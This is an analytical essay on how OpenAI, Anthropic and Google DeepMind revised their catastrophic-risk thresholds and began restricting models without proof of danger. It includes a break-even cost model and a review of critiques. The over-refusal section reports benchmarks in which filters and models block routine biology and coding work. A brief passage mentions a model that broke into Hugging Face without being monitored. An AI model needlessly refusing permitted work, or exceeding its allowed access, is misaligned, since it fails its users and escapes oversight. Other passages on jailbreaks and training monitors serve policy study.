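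In cybersecurity, the new wording did lower the threshold for High. In 2023, a model had to produce working demonstrations of valuable exploits against hardened targets, or carry out a whole operation when given a detailed strategy. In 2025, the targets only had to be "reasonably hardened", and a model could also qualify by automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws.

GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, had not shown that it could break hardened software, so OpenAI would have had a stronger case for rating it below High under the 2023 wording. But it might still have qualified as High under that wording's other criterion, since it completed most of OpenAI's simulated attacks. The change in wording may have made the February 2026 designation possible, but it does not explain the timing, because the new, easier-to-meet wording had been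 in force for almost ten months and OpenAI had kept several models below High under it.

OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 frameworks set essentially the same Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so GPT-6 Astra would have met it under either. The consequence of meeting it changed, however. In 2023, OpenAI committed not to develop a model further if it remained Critical with safeguards in place. The 2025 framework instead requires adequate safeguards during development.

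According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August 2026 that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI therefore began rewriting the framework after it had raised its risk assessment.

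### Anthropic's threshold for known weapons

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, applied the label ASL-3 to both models and safeguards. A model qualified if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with resources such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

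In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this broad definition with separate thresholds for particular abilities. The weapons threshold covered significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science or engineering degree. Anthropic reasoned that such help "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause this kind of damage. The company also turned its autonomy threshold into a checkpoint that called for more testing, because it had decided that autonomous abilities at the level it first set did not need ASL-3 protections.

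The newer weapons threshold covered fewer kinds of danger than the 2023 original, which a model could also have met by making experts more dangerous or by enabling catastrophic cyberattacks. Anthropic nevertheless raised its risk assessment under the narrower wording when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The uplift in Anthropic's planning trial would have been at least as relevant to the 2023 definition, so the change in wording cannot explain the higher assessment.

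On 14 May, Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, which may have made ASL-3 easier to adopt. The standard had previously excluded only insiders working for highly sophisticated states. Anthropic explained that the danger came from many people getting unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting around its safeguards) than through theft. That argument is reasonable, but the amendment also reduced what the company would have to do if it judged a model dangerous.

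The policy's third version, in February 2026, limited the threshold to chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had previously committed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If crossing a threshold no longer threatens to halt a company's work, the company has less reason to avoid admitting that a model has crossed it.

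### The rewriting of CB-2

Anthropic has changed its higher weapons threshold more often. In March 2025, it added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-2, instead covered models that could significantly help moderately resourced attackers, including teams with expert support, who might use novel weapons to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

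A model might "significantly help" a team that already has experts just by finding papers and correcting mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that, read literally, the wording already applied to many models. In May 2026, it rewrote the threshold in version 3.3 of the policy to require that a model "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team should be able to do everything from designing an agent to spreading it without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

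In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the change as "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It added that its past arguments that a model was below the old threshold would also work for the new one. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, quotes the passage in its record *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

Some evidence supports Anthropic's account. In its February report, Anthropic described the threat in terms of moderately resourced attackers but concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to "already well-resourced actors". It was therefore already applying a standard closer to the later text. A threshold that many ordinary models meet is also little use as a warning, and Anthropic had openly admitted this problem before changing the threshold.

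But the assessment of Opus 4.6 still concerned uplift, and a model can provide a lot of uplift without replacing a leading specialist. Anthropic wrote in its public record of policy changes that version 3.3 "revises our threshold", and its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section titled "Updated threshold for development of novel biological and chemical weapons". ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic reused its old arguments without repeating the analyses, and that outside reviewers or regulators might judge the change differently.

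Anthropic's reassurance also addresses the less important case, a model below the old threshold. A model that could not significantly help a team of experts could not replace a world-leading specialist, so most arguments that a model was below the old threshold will also apply to the new one. The harder case is a model that was above the old threshold but is below the new one. Anthropic's statement does not rule out that such models exist, and its remark about the literal wording implies that they do.

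Anthropic lowered the amount of damage a weapon must be able to cause to meet the threshold, so the claim that old arguments carry over has an exception. In February, the weapon had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A footnote in the current policy refers to consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. If Anthropic had cleared a model because it could help only with a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, that argument would now fail.

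On a literal reading, Claude Mythos Preview might have been over the old threshold, but it is clearly below the new one. The specialists who tested it typically judged that it could save an expert meaningful time. Anthropic could reasonably have called that significant help, although the old threshold also required extreme damage. The new threshold requires a model to replace one of the world's best specialists, and saving an expert time falls well short of that.

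The threshold is also harder to reach because a model must cover the whole process, which the policy lists as design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that a model could replace a specialist in each of these four stages. If the chances are independent, the probability that it could do so in all four is 41%. The true figure would be higher, because a model that is good at one stage is more likely to be good at the others. Still, as with OpenAI's Critical level in biology, one weak stage is enough to argue that a model is below the threshold.

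"Clarification" fairly describes Anthropic's intent, but the new wording is stricter overall. It also helped Anthropic avoid a higher risk verdict, because Anthropic might have had to declare that several models had crossed CB-2 if it had kept the old wording and applied it literally.

### The cyber category that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a category for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 described a model that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. Anthropic wrote that this might pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 removed the category without settling the threshold or the safeguards. Anthropic continued to test for the ability.

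Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview only six weeks after removing the cyber category from its policy, and withheld the model from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The company presents the policy as covering the few catastrophic risks it prioritises most, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Cyberattacks may seem less likely than pandemics to cause harm on that scale.

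Mythos Preview had the ability described in version 2.2, but Anthropic still could not have formally ruled on whether it crossed the threshold, because that version did not specify one. Under both versions, Anthropic had to base its concern about cyberattacks on its own judgment of the evidence. This is the clearest case of a developer becoming more worried while its written rules became less strict.

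### Google DeepMind and expected harm

Google DeepMind's earlier threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons focused on whether a model could significantly assist someone with few resources. In version 3 of its framework, from September 2025, the threshold depends on whether a model's help to attackers with low to medium resources would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company said it now assesses real-world harm more directly, instead of focusing mainly on what a model can do in isolation.

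The new definition includes better-resourced attackers, which should make the threshold easier to reach. But a model must also change the expected outcome, so an accurate answer that an attacker could not use, or could easily have found online, does little to meet the threshold. Google DeepMind's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's help with biological weapons was largely limited to saving time. Outside testers thought it might save time for people with technical training but had "minimal and sometimes negative utility" for people with less training.

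Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached it under the previous framework. The threshold's new wording may explain the difference, but Google DeepMind also had new evidence. It had concluded after further analysis that Deep Think was below the danger line, and it had seen preliminary results from a laboratory trial in which novices used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. It considered these results a useful signal of how much a model's information helps with physical work. Google DeepMind has not published a comparison that applies both versions of the threshold to the same model, which would be needed to separate the effect of the wording from that of the evidence.

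In cybersecurity, the company's models reached the alert threshold under both frameworks, so the move towards expected harm did not automatically lower its verdicts.

### Whether verdicts rose when the wording changed

Verdicts mostly did not rise soon after developers made their thresholds easier to reach, which suggests that the rewriting did not cause the upward revisions. OpenAI made its High threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach in April 2025 but did not treat a model as High until February 2026. Its Critical verdict on Astra came 17 months after it last revised its thresholds, under a definition that had hardly changed since 2023.

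Some of the rewording should have led to lower risk verdicts. Anthropic applied ASL-3 after narrowing its definition, and it became most concerned about cyberattacks after deleting them as a category. The clearest change of verdict soon after a rewrite was a downward one, by Google DeepMind. OpenAI first designated a model High in biology three months after its new framework, but the old definition would probably have led to the same result.

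Rewriting the thresholds may still have affected individual verdicts, perhaps raising the one on GPT-5.3-Codex and keeping some of Anthropic's models below CB-2. Because the changes raised some verdicts and held others down, they cannot alone explain a steady rise across three companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both made the consequences of a warning less burdensome for themselves, which may have been the more important change. Lighter consequences might make a developer more willing to report danger, but neither company has given them as a reason for raising a risk assessment.

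### Proposals for common thresholds

Developers can revise these definitions largely as they choose, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a change is an improvement or a weakening. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and that without records of changes, observers could not easily tell why. Anthropic does publish such records, so outsiders can see that its "clarification" was also a revision.

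All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues criticise subjective terms such as "severe", which Google DeepMind uses in its thresholds, because readers cannot measure them. Companies may have a reason to stay vague, however, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, with companies free to set stricter thresholds. They worry that a company with a weaker threshold puts pressure on the others to match it. In cybersecurity, they think a common minimum is feasible at the level of OpenAI's High threshold, because Google DeepMind's danger line describes roughly the same harm. They don't yet see a way to agree on a common version of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which has no equivalent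 at the other two companies.

Their method expresses a threshold as expected harm. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. California's law on advanced AI counts damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic. That is only 0.2% of the central estimate, far less than the estimate's uncertainty, and the law concerns single incidents rather than annual totals. The researchers describe their figures as illustrative. Their method would make companies' assumptions easier to compare, but it could not yet give a precise limit.

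OpenAI has also called for shared rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI did not specify the exact limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model had reached a limit. Perplexity is easy to compare across models, but it measures general ability and would not show whether a model could help a novice make a weapon.

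### Proposals for intermediate warning levels

Another proposal is to add warning levels between the existing thresholds, especially between CB-1 and CB-2. Each level would be based on a measure of one specific obstacle to making a weapon, such as how long a step takes people in an uplift trial, or how often an expert has to correct the model. A developer would decide in advance which results required more protection. It could then act on evidence it can collect, without having to show that a model could support an entire weapons programme.

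Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already do part of this, while OpenAI moved in the opposite direction by abolishing its Medium level. Anthropic has suggested that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for AI that automates research, but it has not added any for weapons. It does plan to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the most likely routes to novel weapons.

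Intermediate levels would need reliable measurements, but the uplift trials that developers can finish before a release are so small that a result could land above or below a warning level by chance. More levels would also give developers more definitions to revise.

OpenAI has adopted a simpler trigger for some of its safeguards. Constantin reports that the company now requires continuous monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. To apply this rule, OpenAI only has to compare the model with Sol, rather than decide whether it is close to enabling a catastrophe. The monitoring increases computing costs by about 20%, and OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

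The comparison can still be wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a structured, evidence-based account of safety before any advanced training run of this kind continues. The company was still working on a framework to formalize such practices.

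## Why developers began to act without proof of danger

Before 2025, developers usually cleared a model if their tests had not shown it was dangerous. From May 2025, first Anthropic and then OpenAI restricted new models because their tests had not shown the models were safe. In practice, this reversed the burden of proof when the evidence was inconclusive.

| Evidence about the model | Restrict only if danger is shown | Restrict unless safety is shown |
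|---|---|---|
| It fails basic tests | Clear | Clear |
| It passes written tests, but nobody knows whether it would help a novice | Clear | Restrict |
| It has carried out the dangerous task | Restrict | Restrict |

In 2023, leading models still did badly on many basic tests, so it made little difference whether developers required proof of danger before acting. By 2025, models were beating experts on written biology tests, but nobody had shown whether they could guide a novice through laboratory work. The burden of proof therefore became important partly because models had improved.

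### How OpenAI and Anthropic explained the change

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o is typical of the earlier approach. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the card stated that the model "does not advance biological threat creation capabilities" enough to reach the Medium level.

On 18 June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. The company said it expected coming models to reach High and did not think it acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. It also acknowledged that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. OpenAI had been uncertain about GPT-4's effects too, but it now treated uncertainty as a reason to act.

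Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision on ChatGPT agent in posts that Nolan quoted in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025). He could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. He also wrote that in 2024 models may have offered only what people could find through a search, but that this was no longer true.

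At Anthropic, the evidence changed more than the rule did. The company cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 because it judged the model "sufficiently far below" the threshold, but three months later it could not conclude the same about Claude Opus 4. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

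A company that wants evidence of safety may not be reassured by a null result, as one of Anthropic's own trials shows. In 2024, eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) it pointed out that everyone had done surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had thought. The trial was too small to settle whether Claude provided uplift or how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

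Regardless of how dangerous Opus 4 was, Anthropic also wanted to practise using stronger protections before they became necessary. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give its next most advanced model these protections, even if it had not yet established a need for them. Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on important tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. These results supported the decision, but Anthropic seems to have made the plan before it had them.

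Waiting for a firm answer would also have been slow. Anthropic explained that it takes longer to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold the closer the model comes to it. The company could release Opus 4 and continue testing it by applying the protections first.

### The break-even probability

A developer may have good reason to restrict a model even if it thinks the model is probably below the threshold. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, and L the expected harm if it is over the threshold and has no extra safeguards. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, which is the same whether or not the model is dangerous, and e the share of the harm they prevent.

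Without safeguards, the expected loss is pL. With them, it is C + p(1 − e)L. Safeguards are worth their cost when they make the expected loss smaller, which happens when

p > C / (eL)

Suppose C is 0.2, e is 0.5 and L is 10, with C and L in the same units. The break-even probability is then 0.2 / (0.5 × 10), or 4%.

| Probability that the model is over | Expected loss without safeguards | Expected loss with safeguards | Better choice |
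|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.3 | No safeguards |
| 4% | 0.4 | 0.4 | Either |
| 6% | 0.6 | 0.5 | Safeguards |

If the developer raises its estimate of the chance that the model is above the threshold from 2% to 6%, it should start restricting the model, although there is still a 94% chance that the model is below the threshold. A small change in the evidence can therefore reverse the decision.

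The break-even probability is low in biology mainly because the possible harm is large. Anthropic describes AI-assisted biological attacks as "low-probability/high-impact scenarios", and Kaplan contrasted COVID, which killed millions, with attacks that might kill ten or 100 people. But L is hard to estimate, and Anthropic acknowledged that its staff disagree about the size of the risk. If L were 2 instead of 10, the break-even probability would be 20%.

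A company that wants to practise using safeguards has a reason to apply them at an even lower probability of danger. If the experience is worth V, the break-even probability becomes (C − V) / (eL). With V at 0.1, this probability falls from 4% to 2%. If V is greater than C, the company should apply the safeguards even to a model it knows is harmless. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High mainly to prepare for later models, so that designation is weak evidence of how dangerous it thought GPT-5 was.

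More costly measures need stronger evidence. If withholding a model cost 3 and prevented a harm of 10, the break-even probability would be 30%. A developer that put the probability of harm at 6% would be right to release the model with added safeguards.

These numbers are invented. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 explanations give no probabilities or estimates of harm, so readers cannot check whether the companies became more worried about their models or more willing to pay for protection.

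### Costs for legitimate researchers

One drawback of safeguards is the computing power that filters use, which Anthropic described as moderate. Filters also block some people's legitimate requests.

Anthropic accepted a large loss of usefulness in biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. It deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Developing a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August reduced the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%, mainly by allowing more everyday health and educational questions. But Anthropic still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

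Anthropic argued in its defence that harmful and useful work can look alike. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocks work on toxins would also block research like this.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) measured how well models and filters distinguish routine tasks from dangerous ones. It gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. In one of these, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file shows that the protein is toxic. Across 16 combinations of model and scaffold, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones.

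Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model could reason about the request. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself refused only 4%. The researchers think the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen". They deliberately made the test hard for such filters by using many alarming words in the routine tasks and avoiding them in the dangerous ones. But someone planning an attack could also avoid alarming words.

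SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found a much smaller problem with models refusing harmless questions. It tested 52 models on 542 expert-written questions, 144 of which were harmless. Almost every model answered almost all the harmless questions, and even the most restrictive answered 75%. Most of the questions that models wrongly refused were close to dangerous subjects.

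The two studies defined legitimate work differently. SecureBio thinks models should answer some research questions only for verified researchers, and many of the routine tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* involve such questions. Those tasks also have many steps, and a refusal at any step can end the task. Together, the results suggest that safeguards hinder specialists much more than students or patients.

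Some specialists have described safeguards hindering legitimate research. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked six models about using saponin to break open human cells in clinical samples, a step in a method for identifying microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other five answered, and a molecular biologist gave the highest mark, 85%, to answers from two open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of those answers cost five cents. *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers* describes how safeguards interfered with designing a vaccine against Lassa fever, after Nigeria's government asked scientists to develop one. These are individual cases, but they concern work that might save lives.

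Programmers face a similar problem. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new cyber filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Developers can reduce these drawbacks by exempting people they have vetted. Anthropic included such exemptions in its ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI planned in June 2025 to give vetted institutions more helpful models for biology. Exemptions help established laboratories most, because a student or a small research group may find it harder to qualify.

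Open-weight models also limit how much harm safeguards can prevent. SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions, and it estimated that closed models were only about four months ahead in capability. If attackers can switch to an open-weight model, e might be 0.1 instead of 0.5, which would raise the break-even probability in the example from 4% to 20%. Safeguards are therefore most valuable on a model that is far more capable than any open-weight model.

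*RefusalBench* (2026) calls it an open question whether strict filters prevent meaningful uplift or mainly impede legitimate research. Refusal rates alone cannot settle it, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a high rate does not show how much harm comes from refusing legitimate requests. But a model can become safer without becoming less useful. After Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's filters, SecureBio found that the model's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, while it answered harmless ones no less often.

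### Criticism of the developers' reasoning

Zach Stein-Perlman, who analyses AI companies' safety claims, argued in June 2025 that developers reported strong test results without explaining why those results meant their models were safe. For example, OpenAI's o3 had matched or beaten experts on most of the company's biology tests, but OpenAI still judged it below High and did not explain what result would have changed its mind.

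Reed and colleagues found a similar gap in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model only with other Gemini models. When they added human scores, Gemini beat experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons favoured the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

The developers could reasonably reply that written tests are weak evidence of help in the laboratory. But if so, a developer needs other evidence to clear a model that does well on them. Anthropic gave some reasons for treating its two Claude 4 models differently. Opus 4 had done substantially better on tasks about acquiring viruses and had worried expert testers more, while Sonnet 4's smaller gains did not approach the levels that concerned Anthropic. But to avoid encouraging misuse, Anthropic withheld details of the threats it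 had prioritised, which makes it difficult for outsiders to judge whether it had set those levels sensibly.

The precautionary designations partly answered Stein-Perlman's objection, because OpenAI no longer relied on the claim that its model lacked the dangerous ability. In *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, he observed that, for the first time, OpenAI's argument for releasing a model depended on its safeguards. He agreed with OpenAI that ChatGPT Agent might be dangerous, but thought it had not ruled this out for o3 either.

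If the safeguards are the main reason to consider a model safe, their quality matters more than the exact finding about the model's capabilities. OpenAI reported that its training prevented bad answers to 88% and 97% of requests in two sets of tests, and that its monitor caught 84% in another. Stein-Perlman doubted that these safeguards would stop a determined user, who could look for a reliable jailbreak and open new accounts after a ban.

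Anthropic responds that making a weapon takes a long time and requires repeated help. If someone needed five answers, and each had an independent 16% chance of getting past a monitor, the chance of getting all five on the first try would be about one in 10,000. But a universal jailbreak, which reliably defeats the safeguards, could let all five through. Anthropic therefore focuses on making these jailbreaks hard to find and offers rewards for reporting them. According to Perrigo, the rewards programme had uncovered one by May 2025, and Anthropic then fixed it.

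Some outside reactions were critical, but Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. Teran still asked how well OpenAI's protections would resist jailbreaks and how the company would decide which researchers to trust.

Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, wrote in a 2024 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence that people conclude a model is probably safe if it fails a test, but if it passes, they can object that the test was much easier than making a weapon. Testers then write a harder one. Righetti warned that by 2025 or 2026, models might match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly action.

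He proposed agreeing in advance on a test that would justify such action. In his example, non-experts would each get $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI help, and the rest would have only the internet.

A precautionary designation avoids part of this problem because the developer acts before any test settles the question. But Righetti was also concerned with much more drastic measures, such as pausing development, which still call for a decisive test. The large laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came closest to his proposal, but it was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. A developer that had agreed to wait for a statistically significant result on the trial's main measure would have added no safeguards. An agreed test therefore needs enough participants to detect the smallest effect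 that would justify action.

In 2026, outside reviewers also questioned Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. They agreed that the finding was probably correct, but thought it relied too much on the subjective judgments of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic also gave the model only one million tokens, worth about $50, for an RNA sequence design task. The reviewers estimated that people who did the same task had two to ten times the resources, so the model's score may have understated its ability.

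They were most concerned that Anthropic had not asked outsiders to check its biological and chemical assessment, although it had done so for some other risks. Automated tests are saturated, which is a good reason to rely on experts, but this reliance also makes an independent check more valuable. Anthropic restricts models that might help with known weapons because it cannot rule out the danger. For novel weapons, it still relies on evidence that the model lacks the ability.

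### Reporting standards

Reporting standards could make such reasoning easier to check. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one for chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Developers following it would describe each test, how they drew out the model's abilities, how people performed on the test, and how the results led to their conclusion.

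Under STREAM, developers should also state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what would prove their overall conclusion wrong, and whether they decided this before testing. They should report any notable disagreement about the results and how long they had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent organisation, which provides a statement for the report. This would partly address Anthropic's concern about revealing its threat scenarios.

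Reed and colleagues, some of whom had helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven, which included specifying what would prove its conclusion wrong. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the results are a baseline rather than evidence that the companies ignored it.

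Anthropic did not specify what result would lead it to remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4. This omission is especially important because the designation was precautionary, and a temporary precaution can easily become permanent without a condition for ending it.

STREAM assesses how well a developer reports its tests, and a clear report can still describe a bad test. Its first version covers only automated benchmarks, so it does not score the human trials and expert judgments that Anthropic's verdicts increasingly depend on, though McCaslin and colleagues added preliminary guidance for human trials.

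### What may have influenced the timing

Developers may have chosen when to raise their risk assessments partly for reasons other than evidence of danger. There is good evidence that one reason was whether their safeguards were ready. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had paid outsiders to test its new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by looking for jailbreaks. OpenAI had put early versions of its biology safeguards on o3, which it rated below High, and used the experience to improve them.

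Once a company has built safeguards, applying them to another model costs less. If C falls from 0.2 to 0.08 in the earlier example, the break-even probability falls from 4% to 1.6%. A developer that had left a model unrestricted at a probability of 2% would then restrict an identical one.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prepare early. Its policy would have prevented it from releasing a model until the required protections were in place, and it could have lost customers as a result. Kaplan told TIME, "We really don't want to impact customers," and said the company was trying to be "proactively prepared".

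On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the range of insider threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The timing suggests that it may have been fitting the standard to what it could achieve by the launch, although the company gave a different reason. Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company for abandoning a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

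Companies have also acted before their safeguards were ready, so readiness cannot explain every case. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, it had to pause internal work that did not yet meet its new requirements. Anthropic used a very broad biology filter on Fable 5 because it had not finished a precise one. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

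There is less evidence that companies copied each other. OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in biology eight weeks after Anthropic applied ASL-3. By late August 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their strongest models might pose a biological danger. Anthropic argues that its policy encourages a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build the best safeguards, and Anthropic's example may have made it easier for others to act.

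But OpenAI had warned in February, three months before Anthropic acted, that its own models were on the cusp of High. Its June notice does not mention Anthropic. The companies were also developing models of similar ability and using some of the same outside testers, including SecureBio, so they could have reached similar conclusions at about the same time without influencing each other.

Competition can also discourage caution, because users may leave if a company blocks too many of their requests. Anthropic tried to keep its filters narrow partly so that Claude would not become less useful than its rivals.

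Critics sometimes suspect that developers issue warnings to advertise how powerful their models are. OpenAI's public statements have at times been firmer than its reports. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote in the system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the model was High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high'" in a post on X. His post made the model sound more impressive than the evidence supported.

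This shows that OpenAI publicised the verdict, but not that it chose the verdict or its date for publicity. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November, OpenAI had forecast that models would soon cross the threshold, and it then rated its next programming model below High. A company interested only in attention could have announced a High model sooner and avoided the burden of restricting it.
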